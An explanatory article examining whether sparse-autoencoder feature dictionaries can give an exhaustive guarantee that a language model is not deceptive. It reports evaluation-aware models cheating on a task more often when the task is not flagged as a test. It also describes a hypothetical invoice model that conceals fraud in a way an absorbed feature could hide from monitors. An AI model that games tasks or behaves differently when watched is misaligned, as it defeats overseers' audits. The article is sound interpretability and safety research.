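# Enumerative safety: can a complete list of a model's features show that it is aligned?

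## What is a feature dictionary, and how is one made?

Enumerative safety, which Anthropic researchers proposed in 2022, is a way of checking an AI model by listing every feature it represents. Auditors would rule out deception or dangerous goals by inspecting the list and how the model uses each feature. The main candidate for such a list is a feature dictionary, a very large set of directions that an auxiliary network learns from the model's internal activity. The auxiliary network is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

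### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. The list may have 512 or 1,024 entries in the small models that researchers often study, and is much longer in large models. The activation is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

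The simplest way to find out what an activation encodes is to examine its numbers one at a time. In many layers, each number is the output of a single neuron. Some neurons in vision models are easy to interpret because they respond to curves or to dog heads. Language models are harder to interpret this way, because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. An auditor learns very little from seeing only that it is active, because any of these inputs could have activated it.

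Part of the trouble may be the choice of axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that lie along the two axes of a plane, one to each neuron. If both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features are as distinct as before, and rotating them back gives each its own neuron again. Researchers therefore look for directions in the activation space, whether or not they line up with neurons. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this idea by treating an activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength with which its feature is present.

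A feature is something the model itself represents, and most work in the field assumes that it takes the form of a direction. A more precise definition is hard to find. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They had one in mind as they wrote, roughly that a feature is a property that a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to, but they said they were not very attached to it.

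### Superposition

A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are almost at right angles. In superposition, a layer uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap somewhat.

Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a toy network that had to compress five numbers into two and then recover the five. Each number stood for a feature, and the experimenters controlled how often each feature was present. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, in directions at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. With five equally important features, each present about one time in twenty, it kept all five, and their directions formed a regular pentagon.

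The network can fit five features by arranging their directions in a pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart and the rest 144 degrees apart. To read a feature back, it measures how far the activation extends along that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. The network's last step is a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so the −0.81s become zero. A small negative offset before the ReLU removes the 0.31s, and the network lengthens its directions slightly to make up for the offset.

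If the first and third features are present together, each gives a reading of 0.19 before the offset is applied, while the absent second feature gives 0.62. This cross-talk is called interference. It does little harm overall if such coincidences are rare, which is why superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that almost all the features are absent on any one input.

These were tiny networks with synthetic features, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks. The case for building dictionaries assumes that much of it does.

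### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

If the hypothesis is right, each activation in a real model is the sum of a few directions from a large unknown set. Finding that set is called dictionary learning. It requires working out the strengths of thousands of possible directions from a few hundred known numbers, which Bricken and colleagues point out is possible only because few directions are active at once. They preferred a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a fairly weak tool, to the strongest available algorithm partly because a more powerful one might find features that the model itself cannot read. An SAE closely resembles the model's own layers, so it should have about the same abilities.

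The equations below are, in simpler symbols, those that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a production model of Anthropic's. The SAE takes in an activation $\mathbf{x}$, a vector of $D$ numbers. It has $F$ internal units, with $F$ usually much larger than $D$. Each unit is a latent, one entry in the dictionary. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a value for every latent $i$:

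$$z_i = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a list of $D$ learned weights and $a_i$ is a learned offset. The encoder multiplies each number in the activation by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds the offset. If the result is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero and the latent is off for this token.

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from the latents that are on:

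$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{c} + z_1 \mathbf{d}_1 + z_2 \mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + z_F \mathbf{d}_F$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ in the model's activation space, and these $F$ directions are the dictionary. The vector $\mathbf{c}$ is learned and is the same for every token, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the rebuilt activation.

Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

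$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } \left[\, \sum_{n=1}^{D} (x_n - r_n)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i\, |\mathbf{d}_i| \,\right]$$

The average runs over the training activations, and $x_n$ and $r_n$ are the $n$-th numbers in the original activation and the rebuilt one. The first term inside the brackets is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between $x_n$ and $r_n$. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the active latents' values, each multiplied by the length of its direction, $|\mathbf{d}_i|$. Without that length factor, training could lower the penalty just by making the values tiny and the directions long. The researchers choose the number $\lambda$, which sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy.

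In a toy example with $D = 3$ and $F = 4$, the activation is (3.4, 4.2, 2.4). Every direction has length 1, each latent's encoder weights equal its direction, every encoder offset is −0.4, and the decoder constant is zero.

| Latent | Direction | Activation times weights | After offset | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
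| C | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| D | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.12 | −0.52 | 0 |

Two latents are on. The decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2), which leaves a remainder of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and a squared error of 0.36. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, the penalty is 0.8 × (5 + 2) = 5.6 and the loss is 0.36 + 5.6 = 5.96.

Setting A to 5.4, B to 2.4 and C to 0.2 would reproduce the activation exactly. The error would be zero, but the penalty would be 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so the loss would be higher than that of the imperfect reconstruction. Because training minimizes the loss, further training would not remove the remainder in this example. If the model had a feature along C's direction that was weakly active on this token, the dictionary would show it as absent.

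Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The team counted a latent as dead if it stayed off throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary and 65% of those in the largest were dead.

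Training feature dictionaries also takes a lot of computation. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, and training them took over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) extended the collection to the Gemma 3 models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

Later designs change this method, partly because the penalty depends on the size of the latent values as well as on how many are nonzero. In the example, it pushed A down from 5.4 to 5.0. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest latent values for each activation and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. A transcoder learns to predict the output of one of the model's sublayers from that sublayer's input, so its latents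 describe a step of computation. A crosscoder rebuilds activations from several layers, or from several models, with a single shared set of latents.

### How a latent gets its label

Training produces a numbered list of directions without descriptions, so someone has to work out what each one responds to. Researchers usually start by running a large body of text through the model and collecting the passages on which a latent is most active. For each latent they discuss, Templeton and colleagues show examples from the 20 passages that activate it most strongly. For latent number 31,164,353 in their largest dictionary, those passages are about the Golden Gate Bridge.

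Nobody can read passages for millions of latents, so language models write most of the labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used a procedure that also tests each label. A language model writes a label based on text where the latent is active, then predicts from the label alone how active the latent will be on other text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, so a perfect label would score 1.

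The first five latents in one of their dictionaries are fairly representative of the results. The label "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. A label about words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and one about actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11, worse than no label. The highest score, 0.57, was for a latent that responds to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names, which are not really a single concept. Even so, the average score was higher than those for single neurons and for random directions.

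Templeton and colleagues picked four latents with clear meanings and had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating passages for each one fitted its label. The passages that activated a latent strongly all fitted, but those that activated it weakly fitted less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. It was harder to test whether a latent activates every time its supposed subject comes up, and the team left most of that work for later.

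Labels of this kind describe what switches a latent on. To learn what the latent does, researchers turn it up or off and see how the output changes. The cleaner way is to add or subtract along the latent's direction and leave the rest of the activation, including the remainder, unchanged. In the toy case, switching off A subtracts (3, 4, 0) and leaves (0.4, 0.2, 2.4). Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent that responds to apostrophes, and the main effect was to make the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as expected for a latent involved in writing "let's". Templeton and colleagues held the bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They also found a latent that responds to errors in code. Turning it up on correct code made the model produce an error message, and setting it to a large negative value on faulty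 code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the bug.

Both kinds of test can fail, and a label can pass one and not the other. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a label as a hypothesis in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating passages, and better supported if it also predicts the latent's behaviour on unseen near misses and distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

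### Latents and features

The early papers, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use "feature" both for an entry in the dictionary and for whatever the model represents. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind, in *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*, objects that the word then has three meanings: a property of the input, such as being in English; the pattern by which a network represents that property; and an element of a researcher's tool. He would keep "feature" for the first two and call the third a "latent", as Lieberum and colleagues had done in *Gemma Scope*. Whether a model has a feature for numbers, what form that feature takes, and whether a latent in some SAE captures it are separate questions. Using one word for both the feature and the latent makes it easy to assume that a latent does capture the feature.

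Cunningham and colleagues assume that the model has unknown features $\mathbf{g}_j$ and train an SAE to learn directions $\mathbf{f}_k$, aiming for every $\mathbf{g}_j$ to be approximately equal to some $\mathbf{f}_k$. An auditor would need this to hold for the list of features to be complete. But the loss doesn't include the $\mathbf{g}_j$. It measures the difference between the original activations and the SAE's reconstructions, and adds a penalty on the latents. A dictionary can therefore do well in training whether or not its entries match the model's features one for one.

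The length of the list also doesn't show how many features the model has. Shi and colleagues stress that researchers choose the number of latents before training, and that it is distinct from the number of features, which is unknown. *Gemma Scope* contains more than 30 million latents, but Lieberum and colleagues note that many of them probably overlap.

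## How is a complete list of features supposed to show that a model is safe?

People who check AI models would like to be able to say that a model will never do certain things. Elhage and colleagues give "deliberately deceive" and "manipulate" as examples. Their co-author Chris Olah gives "a model will never lie" in a later essay, *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). Such a claim is hard to establish by testing because it covers every input the model could receive, including inputs nobody has thought of. The case for listing features starts from this difficulty.

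### Why tests of behaviour are not enough

A test shows what a model did on one input. Many tests support an estimate of how often the model fails, but they can't show that it never does. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without a single lie. If the inputs it meets in use resemble the test inputs, the auditors can be 95% confident that it lies on no more than about 3 inputs in 10,000. At a million uses a day, it could still lie about 300 times a day. Olah argues more generally that machine learning normally deals with averages over some range of inputs, while safety depends on the worst case and on inputs outside that range.

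Developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Tests are also becoming a less reliable guide to how a model behaves in use, because models increasingly detect that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools for reading the model's internal states. In 43% of the audit transcripts, an AI judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%.

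As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. Claude Fable 5.2, a version of the same model, cheated in 34% of runs on a task that it could complete by cheating. When the first line of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%, so anyone relying on that figure would have underestimated the cheating on this task almost fivefold. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

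### From every input to every feature

Elhage and colleagues proposed to replace a claim about all inputs with a claim about all features. They wanted "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation", a universal quantifier being the logician's "for all". What the auditors would like to know is:

$$\text{for all inputs } x:\ \text{the model does not deceive anyone on } x$$

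There are far too many inputs to check. What the auditors might be able to check is:

$$\text{for all features } f:\ f \text{ plays no part in making the model deceive anyone}$$

The second statement could support the first because a small number of parts can produce a huge number of combinations. Thirty features that are each on or off have more than a billion possible combinations, but there are only 30 features to understand and at most 870 direct connections from one to another. The weights behind those connections stay the same whatever the input. Auditors who understood all the parts could therefore work out what the model would do with combinations that had never occurred, much as a programmer can read code to work out how it will handle untested inputs. Olah says features matter so much because the space of possible activations is exponentially large, and people can only reason about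 it by breaking it into pieces they can consider separately.

In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues say they expect any model that needs to represent the world to have features for deceptive behaviour. A model could hardly recognise a scam email or summarise a spy novel without them. So although a complete list would make it easy to check whether a model has such features, they suggest a subtler claim to check: "all 'deceptive behavior' features do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z". A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce a behaviour.

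The letters are placeholders that auditors would presumably replace with the circuits that determine what the model tells its users. They would have to find those circuits first. A list of features alone would not be enough, because features are not good or bad in themselves and the claim is about how the model uses them.

Researchers could look for deception directly with much less work by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one chosen property in a model's activations. But a probe can only detect a danger that somebody has already thought of, and Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list would also help with "unknown unknowns".

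Olah adds that a direct search can seem to succeed when it has not. His example is a vision model that recognises dog heads. In the layers just before its dog-head feature appears, the model has features for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on one of those layers can combine these features to predict dog heads very accurately, so a researcher might conclude that the layer has a dog-head feature when it only has the snout, fur and eye features. Olah prefers to start from the model's smallest parts, where researchers can check whether a statement about the model is true, and build up from there.

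### Why superposition stands in the way

If every neuron represented exactly one feature, a list of the neurons would be a list of the features. If the features did not line up with single neurons but their directions were at right angles to one another, researchers could find one feature, subtract it from the activations and search the remainder for the next.

Superposition breaks this procedure. In the toy network that arranged five features in a pentagon, removing the first feature's direction leaves a single line. The second and third features now point the same way along that line, at 0.95 and 0.59 of their original lengths, so a strong third feature can produce the same position on the line as a weaker second one.

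Elhage and colleagues call any method that produces the full list a "solution to superposition", and they considered several. Developers could train models that have no superposition. This is easy in toy models, but in large language models they expected it to hurt performance badly, because so many features are rare. For example, language models contain information about several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. Researchers could instead leave the model as it is and work out its feature directions afterwards, which is the purpose of SAEs. They could also combine the two approaches by training a model with somewhat less superposition and then decoding the rest.

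### How confident the proposers were

Olah called the plan "a vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of not working. A complete set of features would give auditors a list to go through that would cover all of a model's behaviour "in some sense". He thought this would require a solution to superposition and a way to understand an enormous number of features, perhaps by grouping them into families. He thought the job might be slightly easier if auditors only had to rule out deliberate failures, but he found it very unclear how to define those.

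His essay does not use the phrase "enumerative safety". It is unclear who coined the phrase, but Cunningham and colleagues used it later in 2023. They define it as using a complete list of a model's features to explain its computations in terms people can understand, "and thereby providing a guarantee" that the model will not deceive or do other dangerous things. They credit the idea to Elhage and colleagues and call it an ambitious dream.

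The word "guarantee" makes the definition stronger than the texts it is based on. Elhage and colleagues wrote only of "a significant step towards" showing that certain types of circuits do not exist.

### The argument in five premises

None of these authors sets out the argument step by step. To reach a guarantee, it needs at least these premises:

1. Everything the model computes consists of features and the connections between them.
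2. The auditors' list contains every one of those features.
3. The auditors correctly understand each entry on the list.
4. Any dangerous disposition would show in the entries or in the connections between them.
5. What the auditors learn about the entries and connections also holds on inputs they never tested.

If all five premises are true, and the auditors inspect everything and find no danger, they can give a favourable alignment verdict. This is a judgement that the model has no deceptive or dangerous dispositions, even on inputs that nobody has tried. If any premise is false, a dangerous model could pass the same inspection, so passing would not show whether the model is safe.

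Suppose a company uses a model to check invoices, and the model conceals evidence of fraud whenever an invoice comes from one particular supplier. The auditors don't know this, but they have a dictionary of the model's features.

The concealment might not depend on any feature for that supplier. Many small effects across the network might add up to different treatment of the supplier's invoices, even if no direction in activation space represents the supplier. Premise 1 would then be false, and even a perfect list of features would leave out what the auditors need.

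The model may instead have a feature for the supplier that the dictionary lacks, which would violate premise 2. The sparsity penalty in SAE training can produce such gaps. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledged that their dictionaries did not capture all the information in a layer's activations.

Premise 3 would fail if the dictionary had the right latent under the wrong label. If the passages that activate the latent most strongly mention several companies, a language model might label it "company names", and an auditor would have no reason to look further. Olah worries about relying on AI for this kind of work, because auditors who use one AI system to check the safety of another have to decide whether to trust the first.

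Premise 4 can fail even when every label is accurate. The auditors might see a latent for the supplier, one for missing paperwork and one for keeping a summary short, all of which a good invoice checker could use. The danger comes from what these latents do together, and the auditors might not recognise it even when they examine the connections.

Finally, the auditors may have studied the connections only on sample text. If they switch latents off one at a time and watch what changes, they learn only how the latents behave on the invoices in the sample, which may not include any from the supplier. In a language model, the attention layers also determine which tokens exchange information separately for each input, so a connection can be strong on one input and absent on another. Elhage and colleagues considered studying a model on narrow ranges of input, where superposition is easier to handle,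 but thought this unlikely to be enough because safety claims need explanations that also hold outside the inputs researchers have studied.

Premise 5 is a problem for the whole strategy. Listing features was meant to avoid relying on a sample of inputs, but an SAE learns its dictionary from activations on a sample of text, and the labels also come from passages in a sample. The SAE can't learn a feature that is never active in its training text. To avoid that reliance, auditors would need an argument that goes beyond the sample, such as one based on the model's weights.

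Moderate confidence in each premise also doesn't justify much confidence in the conclusion. An auditor who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and who thinks they would fail independently, should be only 59% sure that all five hold. The figure could be as low as 50% if the failures tend to happen separately, or as high as 90% if they tend to happen together, but even 90% is not close to a guarantee.

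### Finding one dangerous feature takes much less

Most of these demands don't apply if the auditors only want to find a problem. To show that the invoice checker treats one supplier differently, they need one latent for that supplier, a correct understanding of it, and evidence that the latent changes the model's conclusions. It doesn't matter if the other latents are badly labeled or the dictionary is missing half of the model's features.

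Finding one dangerous feature is enough to show that a model has one, but showing that it has none requires checking every feature. If a model had 100 million features, a dictionary that captured 1% of them might happen to include a dangerous one. Even a dictionary that captured 99% could not show that there were none, because any of the million missing features could be dangerous.

Finding a problem takes some care because, as in the dog-head example, a latent that is active during deceptive text might track something that merely accompanies deception. Even a latent that does represent deception is no evidence of bad intent, since models need to represent deception to understand the world. The auditors would have to change the latent's value and see whether the model's own behavior changes. They can do that for one latent, or for a few hundred, without a complete list.

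### The weak and strong feature hypotheses

The two tasks also rest on different theories of how a model represents things. Lewis Smith distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). In the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses are directions in its activation space, while in the strong version all or the vast majority are.

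Smith considers the weak version well supported because researchers have found many directions that behave like features, such as the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. He points out that these discoveries provide little evidence for the strong version. An SAE can only describe activations as sums of directions, so it would produce directions even if the model also represented things in other ways.

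Smith also identifies an assumption he calls monosemanticity, that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. This could be false even if the strong hypothesis is true. His example is a variable that counts how many times a procedure has repeated. A model might devote a direction to this counter, and a dictionary might find it, but the passages that activate it would have no subject in common. Someone would have to understand the procedure before the counter made sense.

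Enumerative safety needs both the strong hypothesis and monosemanticity to be true, because a large enough catalogue would then be a complete description of the model. The strong hypothesis provides premise 1, at least when the features on the list are directions, and monosemanticity lets auditors go through the list one entry at a time, as premise 3 requires. Strictly, even "the vast majority" is too weak for a guarantee, unless the auditors have some further reason to think that the exceptions are harmless. The weak hypothesis is enough to find one dangerous feature, provided that the feature is among the directions. Smith likewise distinguishes proofs that something exists from exhaustive guarantees.

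Smith doubts the strong hypothesis mainly because a system can know something without any part that represents it. A chess player's habits may always follow the rule for moving a knight, even if nothing in the player's head states that rule. Smith was unsure how many researchers would defend the strong hypothesis if someone spelled it out, but he argued that the plan to check every feature for safety assumes some version of it. He works on SAEs and thinks they can be useful without the strong hypothesis.

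In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident, and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He had come to think one objection was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, he asks, how does the feature understand the concept? A catalogue entry for "deception" doesn't answer that question, so auditors would still have to find out how the model arrives at that feature and what it does with it afterwards.

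## Is there one correct list of features, or does the list depend on how the dictionary is trained?

Auditors can complete a list of features only if there is a definite list to complete. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of its features breaks down into simpler ones. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough SAE might find a model's true features, which would make its dictionary canonical. Researchers have since trained many dictionaries on the same models, changing the dictionary's size or only the random starting point, and the resulting lists differ a good deal.

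### Feature splitting

The smallest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million latents, has one latent for San Francisco. The 4-million dictionary has two, and the 34-million dictionary has eleven. The new latents point in similar directions to the old one but respond to more specific subjects. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had already seen it in a much smaller model with a latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. That latent split into one for the letters, one for the digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

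All three dictionaries have at least one feature for San Francisco, so splitting doesn't affect the conclusion that Sonnet represents the city. But it does change how many features we count for it.

Larger dictionaries also contain latents on subjects that the smaller ones miss. A group of latents about earthquakes appears near the San Francisco latents in the 4-million and 34-million dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues found nothing related in that part of the 1-million dictionary.

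### Feature absorption

In a more worrying kind of splitting, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in *A is for Absorption* using a spelling task. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked it for the first letter of a new word. Because the right answer is always known, they could count every case in which a latent should have been active but was not.

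They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. Then they searched the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, for the latent that best matched each probe. The latents did worse than the probes in every dictionary.

Latent 6510 in one of these dictionaries seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But the latent did not activate on the word "short", even though the model can spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, activated instead.

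The "short" latent, latent 1085, carried the missing information because it had absorbed the feature "starts with S". Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S (1 means that two directions coincide, and 0 that they are at right angles). That is about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510, but latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it added about as much "starts with S" to the activation. Switching it off had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's preference for S over the other letters. When the researchers first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe, switching it off had no significant effect.

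The researchers reproduced this in a toy setting with four features at right angles to one another. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. Then they changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only when feature 0 did, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". One latent now pointed along feature 0 but was inactive whenever feature 1 was present, and another pointed along a mixture of the two.

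The sparsity penalty explains the change. In 100 typical inputs, feature 0 is present in 25 and feature 1 in 5 of those 25, each at strength 1. With a separate latent for each feature, the latent values add up to 25 + 5 = 30. With absorption, a mixed latent rebuilds both features in the 5 inputs that contain them, which takes a value of √2, about 1.41. The values then add up to only 20 + 5 × 1.41 = 27.1. The reconstruction is equally good and the loss is lower, but the latent for feature 0 misses a fifth of the inputs that contain feature 0.

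Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latent is completely off and a single other latent clearly takes over.

Auditors can cope with splitting more easily than with absorption. In one dictionary, "starts with L" had split into a latent for capital L and one for lowercase l. Both were easy to recognise, and together they covered the concept. After absorption, the general latent keeps a label that looks right, and the passages that activate it don't show the cases it misses.

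The model that conceals fraud by one supplier could be such a case. If it conceals something every time the supplier appears, the supplier implies concealment just as "short" implies "starts with S". An SAE trained on enough of these invoices might learn a concealment latent that is off for exactly this supplier, and a supplier latent whose direction includes concealment. An auditor who monitored the concealment latent would then see nothing wrong.

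*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that splitting and absorption follow from the training objective. It derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, including that no latent is active only when another is active. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent that covers labradors, unless the two have the same direction. It must either replace "dog" with latents for separate breeds (splitting) or have a "dog" latent that excludes labradors (absorption).

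Dorrell tested this on an SAE for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. He found no violation among about 3,700 latents, or 14 million pairs, on the SAE's own training data, but violations appeared when he ran the SAE on computer code or on French or German text. His theory covers an idealised dictionary with a plain sparsity penalty, so it does not describe every later design. But it does mean that auditors cannot infer much about how a model organises its concepts from a dictionary's lack of general latents. If a dictionary has a latent for labradors but none for dogs in general, the model may well still represent both.

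### Comparing dictionaries by stitching

Leask and colleagues used a method they call SAE stitching to test whether the extra latents in a larger dictionary contain new information. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. For each latent in a larger SAE, they found the most similar direction in a smaller one. Then they added the latent to the smaller SAE and measured whether the reconstruction improved.

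Adding a latent to the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction if its cosine similarity to every latent already there was below 0.7. The researchers call these novel latents. Adding a latent above that threshold usually made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE then reconstructed the same information twice. These reconstruction latents can instead replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

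In a comparison of dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger one's latents were novel by this test. Adding them all to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing the phrase, not just representing it coarsely.

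The researchers turned the 768-latent dictionary step by step into one with 12,288 latents by adding the novel latents and then swapping the others in groups. The reconstruction improved on average throughout. They got similar results with two *Gemma Scope* dictionaries, but had to set the threshold at 0.4 for those.

Stitching shows that the smaller dictionary in each of these pairs is incomplete. A still larger dictionary might contain more novel latents, so the method cannot show that any dictionary is complete. The squared error of the GPT-2 SAEs was still falling at the largest sizes, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304.

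Some reconstruction latents in the larger dictionary were each similar to several latents in the smaller one. They seemed to combine several simpler latents, which is the reverse of splitting.

### Latents that break down into simpler ones

To test whether large dictionaries consist partly of such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE learned 2,304 directions of its own, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to reconstruct each original direction.

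The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test whether these breakdowns made sense, the researchers gave a language model the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. The model chose correctly in 73% of 1,000 trials, compared with 20% expected by chance. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, as one would expect if larger dictionaries combine the entries of smaller ones.

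These results are good evidence that many latents in the large dictionary are not atomic, but weaker evidence about GPT-2 itself. The meta-SAE left 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained. GPT-2 might also use a feature for Einstein as a unit, with a direction that overlaps those for scientists and German things. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They studied two models and did not test dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

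### Colours and shapes

Leask and colleagues use an example to explain why combinations arise. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with six features: red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. A dictionary with six latents can describe any coloured shape by activating two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so it needs to activate only one at a time.

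If the six directions are at right angles and each feature has strength 1, both dictionaries can rebuild a blue square perfectly. The six-latent dictionary uses two latents, whose values add up to 2. The nine-latent dictionary uses only its "blue square" latent, which points halfway between blue and square and needs a value of about 1.41. Its sparsity penalty is lower whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their values, so training a nine-latent dictionary favors replacing the six features that the model uses with nine combinations.

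The gap grows quickly with more attributes. Objects with five attributes, such as colour, shape, size, texture and position, each with ten possible values, can be described with 50 features but have 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. A dictionary can also fall between these two sizes, for example by having one latent for each pair of colour and shape and one for each combination of size, texture and position.

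| Dictionary | Latents | Active per object | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per value | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| One per pair, one per triple | 1,100 | 2 | 3.15 |
| One per full combination | 100,000 | 1 | 2.24 |

All three dictionaries describe every object perfectly. The longest has 2,000 times as many entries as the shortest but contains no more information. It has no single entry for "blue", which is spread over 10,000 entries, so an auditor who wanted to know what the model does with blue objects would have to find them all.

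The dictionary in the middle is one of ten that differ in which two of the five attributes form the pairs. All ten have 1,100 latents and the same loss, so training could produce any of them.

Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, there is an optimal dictionary that has a separate latent for each activation in the training data. This is because when two latents are active together, a new latent pointing straight at the activation can rebuild it just as well with a smaller total value. In the earlier numerical example of an SAE, latents A and B rebuilt the activation (3.4, 4.2, 2.4) with a loss of 5.96. A fifth latent pointing straight at that activation, with a value of 5.51, would cut the loss to 4.57.

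The number of latents can stop growing before there is one for every activation, because activations in the same direction from the decoder constant can share a latent, and those very close to the constant need none. This limit depends on the training data and on the sparsity weight $\lambda$, which the researchers choose. At the limit, the dictionary is closer to an index of the training data than to a list of what the model represents.

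### Dictionaries from different random seeds

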